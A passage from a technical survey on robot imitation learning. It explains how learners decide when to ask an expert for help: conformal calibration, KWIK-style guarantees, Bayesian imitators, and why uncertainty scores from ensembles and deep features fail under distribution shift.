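In a second test, a four-legged robot followed a path while estimating its position with a camera. It slowed down when the forecast and margin together indicated that the position estimate would soon fail. It followed three paths three times each, at familiar and unfamiliar speed settings. Its final position was generally more accurate than when it used the forecast alone, but most paths took slightly longer. The forecasting network raised so many false alarms that the researchers added a separate rule to detect them and speed the robot up again.

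### When feedback is rare

A car can measure the true distance to its neighbour a moment later without help, but it can observe the correct steering command only when an expert acts. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) adapts the update to this second case. Its method, ConformalDAgger, places an interval around the robot's action and counts an error when the expert's action falls outside it. The width of the interval is the uncertainty score, and the robot asks for help when the width exceeds τ.

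The interval's margin changes only when the expert's action is available:

q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ/p_t)(err_t − α) if the expert acts, and q_{t+1} = q_t otherwise.

Here γ is the step size and p_t is the probability of feedback at step t. If feedback arrives 10% of the time, each observation counts ten times as much, so the margin moves at the same average rate as it would with feedback at every step.

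Zhao and colleagues prove that the share of errors still approaches α in the long run. For a constant step size and feedback probability p, their bound on the difference after T steps is

B/(γT) + 1/(pT).

With B = 1, γ = 0.1 and T = 100, the limit is 11 percentage points with feedback at every step, 20 with feedback at one step in 10, and 110, which is no limit, with feedback at one step in 100. An error that nobody sees doesn't change the margin, so the result can hold only as an average over which steps receive feedback. If the robot is confidently wrong and nobody checks, p is zero and the margin never grows, so somebody has to check some of the steps at which the robot doesn't ask.

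Rare feedback also makes the margin jump. Zhao and colleagues tested the update on forecasts of Amazon's share price, with the true price visible 10% of the time. The update stayed close to its 90% target with small and medium step sizes, but a large step size made the intervals much wider. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee applies over the long run, while robot tasks are finite. In their experiments, the margin reset to its initial value at the start of every episode, and simulated episodes lasted at most 100 steps.

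In the main simulation, a robot moved a cup to a goal, and the expert volunteered feedback at 20% of steps. After five rounds, the expert switched to a different goal. The share of steps with expert feedback immediately rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. The expert's action fell outside the interval in at most 40% of steps with ConformalDAgger and in up to 100% with EnsembleDAgger, whose interval the researchers set at three standard deviations.

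The new goal, like the small car's replaced steering motor, changed the correct response but not the inputs, so an ensemble's variance doesn't reveal the change. The expert's corrections reveal it directly. When the robot instead started from a new position, which is covariate shift, ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed about equally well. The experiment therefore supports online calibration mainly for changes that a novelty score can't detect.

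Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that used a diffusion policy to wipe a line off a whiteboard. When the expert changed from straight strokes to a zigzag, the method led to much more expert help than EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger, and the policy learned a clearer zigzag. The EnsembleDAgger comparison was a weak test of ensembles because it used three samples from one diffusion model instead of separately trained networks.

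The researchers still chose τ by hand. In simulation, they tuned it to 0.06 so that the robot asked few questions before any change, and on the arm they used 0.07. The guarantee covers how often the interval contains the expert's action, but doesn't limit how often the robot asks or fails.

### Calibrating the decision to ask

KnowNo (2023), an early use of conformal prediction in robotics, calibrates when a language model planning a robot's actions should ask for help. It builds a set of candidate actions and lets the robot act only when the set is sufficiently unambiguous (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026, *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*). If someone asks for the cup and there are two on the table, both may stay in the set, and the robot asks which one. With α = 10%, the set contains the correct action in at least 90% of cases. If the robot acts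 only when one candidate remains, and a person otherwise picks the right one from the set, the robot chooses wrongly in at most 10% of cases. Like any split conformal guarantee, this requires new requests to be exchangeable with the calibration requests.

Choosing an action correctly doesn't ensure that the whole task succeeds, so Liu and colleagues calibrate on complete tasks. Their system, R2-VLA, gives a VLA policy similar demonstrations and trains a small network to predict how far the policy's action will be from the expert's. When the prediction exceeds a threshold, the expert acts. *CORA* (2026) uses a related form of calibration to limit harmful actions by software agents that operate phone apps.

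To choose the threshold, Liu and colleagues run every calibration task with each of ten candidate thresholds. Each candidate needs its own runs because an intervention changes what happens afterwards. For each candidate, they calculate the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit. They certify the candidate if this probability is at most 0.5%, which is a 5% risk of error divided among ten candidates. Among the certified candidates, they choose the one that triggered requests for help least often.

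This test is strict. For a 10% limit, 50 runs without a failure aren't enough, because a true failure rate of 10% would produce that result with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.52%, which is still above the test's cutoff. Testing ten candidates on 200 tasks each takes 2,000 runs, or about 33 hours on a real robot at one minute per run.

Liu and colleagues tested R2-VLA with three VLA policies on the four parts of the simulated benchmark LIBERO. Another trained policy served as the expert. Success reached the target in 11 of the 12 settings. The table shows the results for one policy, π₀-FAST. "Random" means the expert acted equally often but at random moments.

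| Part of LIBERO | Target | No help | Random | R2-VLA | Expert's share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 80% | 74.5% | 76.7% | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| Object | 80% | 72.0% | 70.8% | 78.9% | 43.2% |
| Goal | 80% | 70.4% | 77.4% | 83.1% | 41.7% |
| Long | 40% | 34.2% | 37.1% | 42.7% | 66.3% |

The comparison with random help, which was missing from the SafeDAgger experiments, shows that the timing of help matters. Averaged over the four parts, success was 72.0% with R2-VLA and 65.5% with random help. But the expert made almost half of the decisions, and success was only 9 percentage points higher than without help. With fewer calibration runs, the robot had to ask more often, and the expert's average share of decisions was 55.1% with 50 runs, compared with 49.0% with 200.

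The success rates are also closer to the targets than expected from the certification test. To certify an 80% success rate with 200 runs, a candidate may fail at most about 25 times, so it must succeed in at least about 87.5% of runs. In the later evaluation, which used 1,000 runs for each part of the benchmark, the success rate was between 78.9% and 83.2% on the three parts with this target. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent drop, so the calibration runs may have been easier than the evaluation runs.

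R2-VLA also adds the expert's corrections to its store of demonstrations, which changes how the policy acts. The old threshold is no longer certified, so Liu and colleagues recalibrate with fresh runs after each update. These runs must come from the conditions in which the robot will work, so a robot certified in one kitchen would need new runs before the same guarantee applied in another.

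## What has been proved about learners that ask when unsure

Conformal guarantees for a fixed threshold require new situations to resemble the calibration runs. Several theorems about learners that ask for help replace this requirement with assumptions about the expert and about which policies the learner can represent.

### "I don't know" as an answer

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a standard, called KWIK, for learners that ask when unsure. At each step, the learner receives an input and either answers or says "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer in a run must be within ε of the truth. After each "I don't know", the learner observes the correct answer, possibly with noise. The number of times it says "I don't know" must not exceed a fixed limit.

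This kind of guarantee holds for inputs in any order, even one an adversary chooses, so it also covers the sequences that a policy's own drift produces.

The simplest KWIK proof applies when the designer can list N candidate policies, one of them is exactly the expert's, and the expert's answers contain no noise. The learner keeps every candidate that fits all the answers so far.

1. If the remaining candidates all give the same command for a new input, the learner uses it. The expert's policy is one of them, so the command is correct.
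2. If at least two candidates give different commands, the learner asks the expert.
3. The expert's answer must contradict at least one candidate, and the learner removes every candidate it contradicts.
4. Each request therefore removes at least one candidate but never the expert's policy, so the learner makes at most N − 1 requests.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons, there are 90 ways to assign these two roles. The learner can predict fights after at most 89 requests, although 1,024 different groups of patrons could turn up.

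For some tasks, the limit is too high to be useful. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give a similar example to this one in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. Suppose the small car must brake for exactly one of a million possible images and has no information about which. Any new image could be the one, so the car may have to ask 999,999 times. Sayedi and colleagues prove that allowing one mistake lowers the general limit for N candidates from N − 1 requests to about √(2N), which is about 1,400 for a million candidates, but for a car that mistake could be a crash. Their learner also finds out the correct answer after every step.

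Noise also raises the number of requests. Li and colleagues' method needs 738 requests to estimate how often the expert turns left at one fork, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

For a real robot, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that the candidate policies include the expert's. If every candidate drives on gravel as it does on tarmac, they can all agree on the wrong command. The learner then doesn't ask, so it never receives the answer that would expose the error. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem, which *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) later addressed.

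### Five networks are only a sample

Similarly, an ensemble gate lets the policy act when its networks agree. But the KWIK proof requires all the remaining candidates to agree, and five networks are only a small sample of the policies that fit the data.

Suppose that 90% of those policies would drive on at an image and 10% would brake. The probability that five policies drawn at random would all drive on is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and with ten it is still 35%. If the expert would have braked, the gate misses the danger because the policies agree. Training also doesn't draw networks at random. Networks with the same architecture and data may share an error, and adding more of them wouldn't correct it.

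### Leaving the disputed probability to the expert

KWIK learners look for one correct answer, but an expert may choose differently each time. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) allows for this with an imitator that considers many models of the expert, each of which gives every action a probability. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. If these minimums add up to less than 1, it asks the expert with the remaining probability.

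The table shows this for two plausible models and two actions, with invented probabilities.

| Situation | Model A: left, right | Model B: left, right | Minimum: left, right | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fork | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Less familiar fork | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| New junction | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 |

At the well-known fork, the expert's choice is unpredictable, but the models agree on the probability of each branch, so the imitator picks one without asking. It asks only when the models disagree about the probabilities, which is epistemic uncertainty. Ensemble variance fails to distinguish this uncertainty from the unpredictability of the expert's choice at the fork.

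Each model starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights whenever the expert acts. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all higher-ranked models. A smaller α keeps more models and leads to more requests.

Let w be the prior weight of the model that matches the true expert. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never takes an action on its own that the expert would never take, because the minimum probability that the plausible models assign to such an action is zero.

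Let θ be the chance of asking at a given step. Cohen and colleagues also prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite even over an endless run, so requests must become rarer.

Asking rarely also limits how far the imitator's behaviour can differ from the expert's. If the expert would take an action with probability p, the imitator chooses it itself with probability at most p, and hands the choice to the expert with probability θ. The action's total probability is therefore at most (1 + θ)p. If θ is 0.5 at ten steps of a run and zero at all others, no sequence of actions and observations is more than 1.5¹⁰ (about 58) times as likely as under the expert. Cohen and colleagues' final theorem uses this idea to bound the probability of any bad event that would be unlikely under the expert. Unlike DAgger's bound,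 it doesn't assume that the task can restart after a failure.

The numerical limits are extremely loose. With three actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the bound on the sum is about 7 × 10¹⁵. A car making 30 decisions per second could ask half the time for about 60 million years without exceeding the bound.

The imitator did much better in a small simulation of a travel agent choosing restaurants for three clients. It considered about half a million models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked at an average of 487 steps, and no client left because of bad recommendations. About five-eighths of the steps involved no client, which made the task easier, and the models included the true expert by design.

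This is also the hardest premise to meet on a real robot. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. The designer must also choose α well below w without knowing w. The bound on bad events also requires that an action have the same effect whoever chooses it, which isn't true of a car whose driver needs six seconds to take over.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses the same imitator to keep a reinforcement learner close to a trusted policy. It notes that a continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

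### Advice that transfers between similar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study irreversible errors. Their learner never observes how risky its actions are, but it can ask a mentor, who shows what to do in the current situation. The aim is to avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of steps.

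Their main assumption, local generalization, is that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and let π_m(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

If L is 0.02 and the situations are 0.1 apart, using the old advice adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

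Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a learner that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the learner can't use advice from one section to tell which action is safe in another.

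For example, with L = 1, 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests, at least 9,000 sections never receive advice. If situations are spread evenly across the sections, the learner has to guess on about 900,000 steps and guesses wrong on about 450,000 of them. Each wrong guess in this construction adds an average risk of only 0.000025, but the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

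To rule out this case, Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations don't cluster too tightly. Both dimensions measure how freely policies in the class can assign actions to situations.

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm combines a standard online learning method, which proposes an action and limits the number of mistakes, with a distance check, which limits the risk each mistake adds. The learner asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor advised the proposed action. Chernova and Veloso used a similar distance check, but theirs counted demonstrations of any action. The total added risk is at most the number of mistakes multiplied by the most risk any one mistake can add, and Plaut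 and colleagues prove that this total approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

### Irreversible errors in control over time

This first result compares the learner with the mentor only in the situations the learner reaches. If the car drifts onto a bad road, the learner is compared with how well the mentor would drive there, even though the mentor would have stayed off it. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) compare the learner's whole run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start. They prove that, under similar assumptions, the average difference in reward per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help both approach zero. The learner never restarts, and there can be infinitely many states.

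The proof builds on a revised version of the earlier result. If n numbers describe each situation and the run lasts T steps, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of requests shrink roughly as

T^(−1/(2n+2)).

For a million steps, this factor is 0.03 when n = 1, 0.10 when n = 2 and 0.53 when n = 10. It is 0.97 for the 256-pixel images that Kahn and colleagues' simulated drone used. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are not actual risks or request rates. The guarantee improves very slowly when situations have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the factor takes about four million times as many steps.

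Both results require a mentor who answers before the learner acts, but a car in traffic often can't wait for that answer. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is unsafe.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that distance can be measured so that advice for one situation is safe to use in nearby ones. Plaut and colleagues point out that the learner doesn't need to know L or the full description of each situation, only the distance to the nearest relevant example, which an out-of-distribution detector might approximate. But the detector's distances must reflect the differences that matter for safety. Otherwise, the learner may apply advice for a clear road to a blocked one without asking.

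### A reward for abstaining

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, connect abstention to a different kind of distribution shift. They study one-off choices between two options, such as whether to give a patient a treatment. Their learner learns from records of past cases, each giving the patient's characteristics, the option chosen and an outcome between 0 and 1. If it abstains, it receives the average outcome of the two options plus a small bonus p.

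They then suppose that the outcomes for similar patients have changed since the data were collected. The size of the change is at most β in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outcomes must move on average to turn the old distribution into the new one. For policies that choose either option or toss a fair coin between them, Sawarni and colleagues prove that

worst-case value = value with an abstention bonus of β/2 − β.

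Maximising the value with this bonus is the same as maximising the worst-case value, because a change of size β can lower the outcome of an option that is always chosen by the full β. If the option is chosen by a coin flip, each one is used half the time, so the same change lowers the expected outcome by only β/2.

Suppose the average outcomes are 0.60 and 0.54, and β is 0.10. Choosing the first option guarantees 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, while tossing a coin guarantees 0.57 − 0.05 = 0.52. If the second outcome were 0.40, the coin would guarantee only 0.45, so the learner should choose the first option. In general, it should abstain when the two outcomes differ by less than β.

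Sawarni and colleagues find such a policy from data by first selecting all the policies that perform almost as well as the best one. They then build policies that abstain where one of these disagrees with the best, and use fresh data to choose among them. With a fixed bonus, the shortfall against the best policy that never abstains shrinks roughly as 1/n for n past cases, compared with 1/√n in general without the bonus. The method uses disagreement with a formal guarantee, but it considers the whole class of policies, not just a small ensemble. Doing this efficiently is still an open problem, even for common classes such as decision trees.

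The theorem concerns single decisions, not control over time. It assumes that past cases are independent and that one decision doesn't affect the next case. The second assumption is the hardest to meet on a robot. The designer would also need to know β. The theorem covers familiar inputs whose outcomes have changed, as with the replaced steering motor, but not unfamiliar inputs such as the gravel track. Abstaining here means tossing a coin between the two options, so at a fork the car would still take one of the branches, whereas a fallback could stop it.

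## Where uncertainty scores fail in deep and high-dimensional models

The guarantees for learners that ask for help depend on a meaningful distance between situations or on a complete set of candidate policies. A robot with a camera usually has neither. Each image contains thousands of numbers, a deep network turns them into features that no one designed, and an ensemble has perhaps five members. The uncertainty score can then stay low on an unfamiliar road or rise on all roads, including familiar ones.

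### Distances in a thousand dimensions

Suppose an observation consists of d independent numbers that each follow a standard normal distribution. The difference between two such observations has variance 2 in each number, so the squared distance between them averages 2d. For d = 1,000, the distance is about √2,000, or 44.7, and it hardly varies from pair to pair because large and small differences balance out over so many numbers.

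| Dimensions | Average distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 52% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 23% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1.0 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 1.0 | 2% |

In 1,000 dimensions, the nearest of 10,000 training examples is typically about 41 away, so a length scale that suits a robot hand's position is too short. With one demonstration and ℓ = 10, the Gaussian process variance at a distance of 44.7 is almost exactly 1, and a gate with a threshold of 0.5 blocks every new observation, including ordinary ones. With ℓ = 500, the variance at that distance is 0.02 and rises to only 0.13 at four times the distance, so the gate blocks almost nothing.

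A better length scale corrects this, but it doesn't restore the lost contrast. Suppose one of the 1,000 numbers is three standard deviations from its mean, which would be easy to notice on its own. The average squared distance to the training data rises from 2,000 to 2,008, so the distance rises from 44.7 to 44.8, a tenth of its normal variation. A small change in every number is easier to detect. If all 1,000 shift by half a standard deviation, the distance rises to 47.4. A distance score may therefore rise noticeably when an image is slightly darker but barely change when there is a brick on the road.

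Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, set the kernel's length scale ℓ from the data. One of their scores takes 2,888 feature values from a trained network, keeps the 512 directions in which the training features vary most, and whitens them (rescales them to have roughly equal variance). They choose ℓ so that the kernel equals 0.5 at the median distance from a training input to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is about the square root of the number of training inputs. This keeps the kernel in the range where it responds to distance.

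Real features are correlated, so their effective dimension is lower than their number. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured it for image encoders, the networks that turn images into features. They used (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance in one direction. This equals 1,000 if 1,000 directions vary equally and 1 if all the variation is in one direction. It was about 13 for encoders trained on satellite and aerial images and about 31 for those trained on ordinary photographs. In normally distributed data with 13 or 31 equally varying dimensions, distances would vary by about 20% or 13% of their average, compared with about 2% for 1,000 dimensions.

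Whitening reduces this advantage. With 512 equal directions, the figure would be about 3%. But whitening also gives more weight to changes in directions that rarely vary in the training data, and an unfamiliar object may produce such a change.

### Features that merge different images

Distances between learned features should be more meaningful than distances between pixels, because training emphasises what matters for the task. But training also removes what doesn't matter on the training data. The small car's network needs the position of the road's edges but can ignore the surface, because every demonstration was on tarmac. A left bend on gravel may then produce the same features as one on tarmac.

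Feature collapse occurs when a network maps different images to the same features. If an image of gravel has the same features as a demonstrated image, the kernel between them is 1, and the variance on gravel is as low as on the demonstrated image. Changing the threshold or using a more exact Gaussian process cannot help, because the score is computed from features that no longer distinguish the two images.

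*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) imposes two constraints on the features. Sensitivity requires the features to change when the input changes, and smoothness keeps them from changing too much. For a feature extractor h, the two together are

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖,

with a above zero.

Spectral normalisation enforces the upper limit. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the technique normalises each layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm throughout training. The spectral norm is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. Residual connections provide the lower limit by adding a layer's input to its output, so that the layer computes x + g(x). If g stretches distances by at most a factor c, with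 c below 1, the layer scales every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

A Gaussian process output layer then computes the variance from these features. The best-known version is SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process). It needs one network and one pass per image, whereas an ensemble needs several of each. In an illustration in *On Feature Collapse*, the constrained network keeps different inputs apart, and the variance returns to its prior value away from the training data.

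The guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, one layer keeps at least half of any distance, but ten layers may shrink some distances to about a thousandth (0.5¹⁰) and stretch others by a factor of 58. The lower limit also fails for layers that output fewer numbers than they receive, because no continuous function can keep all inputs apart while reducing their dimension.

Even a perfect guarantee that a network preserves distances between inputs would not make those distances reflect relevance to the task. A newly painted wall changes more pixels than a brick in the road, so a network that preserves pixel distances would register the wall as the larger change, even though the brick matters more for driving.

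Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested how well 18 methods distinguish clean ImageNet photographs from mildly corrupted ones. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random corrupted image scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 is chance). DDU, which combines spectral normalisation with an estimate of how common an image's features are, did worst, with 0.675. The Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the training features relative to their spread, did best, but it was the only method tuned on corruptions of the same kind and strength as those in the test, and its advantage vanished on stronger ones. Distance-aware features alone evidently don't make a good detector of subtle shifts.

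Lehmann and colleagues found a related problem in satellite images. They added artificial clouds, sensor noise and blur to the inputs of 15 pretrained encoders and measured how well the overall arrangement of the features was preserved, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. The average was about 0.82 for encoders trained on satellite and aerial images and 0.61 for those trained on photographs, but the first group lost just as much information about the task. It also had a higher share of images that combined a large feature change with a confident but wrong prediction, about 14% compared with 6%. The evidence is correlational and comes from a single random seed, but it shows that stable features are not necessarily reliable.

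### Fitting the features and the Gaussian process together

Deep kernel learning trains the feature extractor and the Gaussian process together, usually by maximising the log marginal likelihood. This criterion works well for choosing a length scale and a noise level, but it can encourage feature collapse when it is also used to fit thousands of network weights.

A calculation with two noise-free training images shows why. Let c be the kernel value between them, and suppose training also chooses the kernel's overall scale s. At the best s, the term that measures the fit to the actions does not depend on the features, so training can improve the objective only by making the determinant of the kernel matrix smaller.

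If the expert's command was 1 for both images, the determinant at the best scale is (1 − c)/(1 + c). It falls from 0.33 at c = 0.5 to 0.005 at c = 0.99, so merging the two images improves the training criterion. If the commands were 1 and −1, the determinant is (1 + c)/(1 − c), which rises from 3 to 199 over the same range, so training keeps the images apart. The criterion therefore favours features that retain differences in the expert's action and discard all others, including a difference in road surface if the expert steers the same way on both surfaces.

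Noise in the model limits this effect, and spectral normalisation works against it. Keller and colleagues instead train the network first, then fit the Gaussian process to its finished features. This prevents the Gaussian process from causing collapse, but any collapse that happened while the network was training remains. They acknowledge this limitation, since they don't force the network to keep unfamiliar inputs apart.

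Fitting a Gaussian process to already learned features can be difficult too. Lehmann and colleagues first used a Matérn kernel, which depends on distance, but the results were unstable for several encoders. They switched to a linear kernel, for which the variance depends on a feature vector's size and direction, not its distance from the training data. Compared with an ordinary output layer, this version roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

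### Networks that agree on a wrong command

An ensemble doesn't require an explicit distance measure, but networks with the same architecture and training data can make the same errors. Suppose the expert would steer −0.1 on a gravel bend and five networks output 0.32, 0.29, 0.31, 0.28 and 0.30. The variance is 0.0002, far below the threshold of 0.01 used for the small car, but the mean command is wrong by 0.4.

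Each network in an ensemble has some error that all the networks share and some that is its own, and the variance across networks measures only the individual error. If the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.9, only about a tenth of the error variance appears as disagreement. Adding networks makes the estimate of that tenth more precise but does not measure the shared error.

The evidence on how much ensemble members differ is mixed. *Deep Ensembles* found clear differences, but Keller and colleagues, citing three later papers, say that members often converge to similar functions. How much the members share probably matters. Lehmann and colleagues built ensembles of five output layers on the same frozen encoder, and these did not prevent the loss of calibration under shift. This is unsurprising because the five members received identical features. Training a single linear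 layer is also a convex problem, so different starting points lead towards the same solution.

By contrast, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, built ensembles of three classifiers drawn at random from a pool that included different architectures. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever calibration method was used. The two studies had different tasks and shifts, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it favours varying the architecture or the pretraining as well as the random seed. Fine-tuning five copies of one pretrained policy gives less variety than training five policies separately.

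### Epistemic and aleatoric scores that rise together

When members do disagree, the disagreement should reflect missing knowledge and not the expert's own variability. For classifiers, a standard formula separates the two:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement.

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads over the options. At a familiar fork, every network gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each. The total entropy is 1 bit, all of it in the first term, the aleatoric part. At a new junction, half the networks might give left a probability of 1 while the other half give right a probability of 1. The total is again 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic because it comes from disagreement between the networks.

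In practice, the two parts are strongly correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues computed both parts with 12 methods, including ensembles and dropout, and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, the correlation was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data, but the researchers estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

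*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) also found that neither this formula nor a second common approach separates the two kinds of uncertainty. An earlier comparison, *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022), found that ensembles separated them best, though the two estimates still affected each other.

A gate that uses only the epistemic part may therefore still stop at the fork. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest taking the two scores from different methods. The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, and its rank correlation with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty was only 0.15. The small car could use a Mahalanobis score to detect gravel and a score from another method to detect forks, and choose its fallback accordingly.

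### Calibration under distribution shift

A classifier is calibrated if its predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A network that is always 90% confident but right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.20.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T fitted on held-out data. If the outputs for two options differ by 4, setting T = 2 lowers the network's confidence from 98% to 88%. But T is fitted on familiar data, so if accuracy on such predictions falls to 60% in fog, the network's confidence is still 88%.

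*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large-scale comparison of accuracy and calibration under shift. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), the comparison found that corrections fitted after training were insufficient under shift, while ensembles stayed better calibrated.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet under 19 kinds of corruption. The older ones became more overconfident as the corruption grew stronger. The recent ones were underconfident on clean images, and their calibration error fell at first because the shift cancelled part of that underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence that offsets the shift. It cut the calibration error of one recent network,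 ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016 on clean images. Under severe corruption, however, it gave another recent network, EVA, a higher calibration error than no correction, by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity levels and 0.034 at the fifth.

Lehmann and colleagues found no such robustness in satellite images. They tested 16 encoders on four classification tasks. The table shows average accuracy.

| Corruption | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
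|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Almost every model became overconfident, with calibration error rising from an average below 0.04 on clean images to between 0.32 and 0.82 under the heaviest cloud. Calibration on clean images was also a poor predictor of which encoder would be best calibrated under moderate cloud (rank correlation 0.07).

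Roschewitz and colleagues instead studied natural shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and regions, by training 420 models for eight tasks. Fine-tuning a large pretrained network gave better calibration than training from scratch, and ensembles of fine-tuned networks worked best overall. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data improved calibration under shift, even for medical images, but often worsened it on familiar data. For ensembles, adding these pictures often worsened calibration under shift as well.

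Tests with artificial corruption may also overstate how well uncertainty scores work. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared corrupted images with images of subtypes the network had never seen, such as an unfamiliar kind of animal within a known class. For the same loss of accuracy, average confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption but only 9.9 points for new subtypes. Similarly, a driving policy that has learned to avoid cars and vans might show a smaller rise in uncertainty when it first encounters a tractor than when its camera lens is dirty.

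All these experiments involve image classifiers, not control policies. They show that a confidence value's meaning can change with the conditions, and that the size and even the direction of the change depend on the network and the data.

### When the ranking survives and when it fails

An abstention gate can still work with poorly calibrated confidence scores, because it only needs them to rank situations correctly. Suppose a network's confidence is 99% where it is right 90% of the time, and 95% where it is right half the time. These probabilities are badly wrong, but a threshold at 97% still separates the two cases.

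Results on ImageNet support this defence. Mucsányi and colleagues measured how often a wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. As they corrupted the images more heavily, accuracy fell below 25%, but this rate stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis score. On clean images, most specialised scores separated errors from correct predictions only about as well as an ordinary network's confidence did.

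On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about as much as on ImageNet, but the ranking deteriorated too. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's much wider range of images explains the difference. A policy trained on a few hundred demonstrations in one kitchen may be closer to the CIFAR-10 case.

Recalibration can't fix uncertainty scores that fail to rank wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) points out that temperature scaling can't create a difference between right and wrong answers if the network's outputs contain none. Feature collapse and shared errors both cause this problem by giving an unfamiliar situation the same score as a familiar one.

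A good ranking within each condition isn't enough either. Suppose the small car fails in clear weather whenever its score exceeds 0.6, and in fog whenever it exceeds 0.3. The score ranks situations perfectly within each kind of weather, but a gate with a threshold of 0.6 misses every fog failure that scores between 0.3 and 0.6, and a threshold of 0.3 stops the car needlessly in clear weather. The gate needs one ranking that holds across all conditions, or a way to detect fog and change the threshold.

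Even a score that ranks every error below every correct prediction can help little when most predictions are wrong. Lehmann and colleagues let the classifiers reject their least confident predictions and concluded that this could not remove confident errors under shift. One of their measures was accuracy after rejecting 10% of images. When overall accuracy is 15%, rejecting only errors raises it to 15/90, or about 17%. To remove all the errors, a classifier would have to reject 85% of the images. The fallback would then handle most of the images, and the acting rate would matter more than the quality of the score.

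### Inputs that someone has chosen

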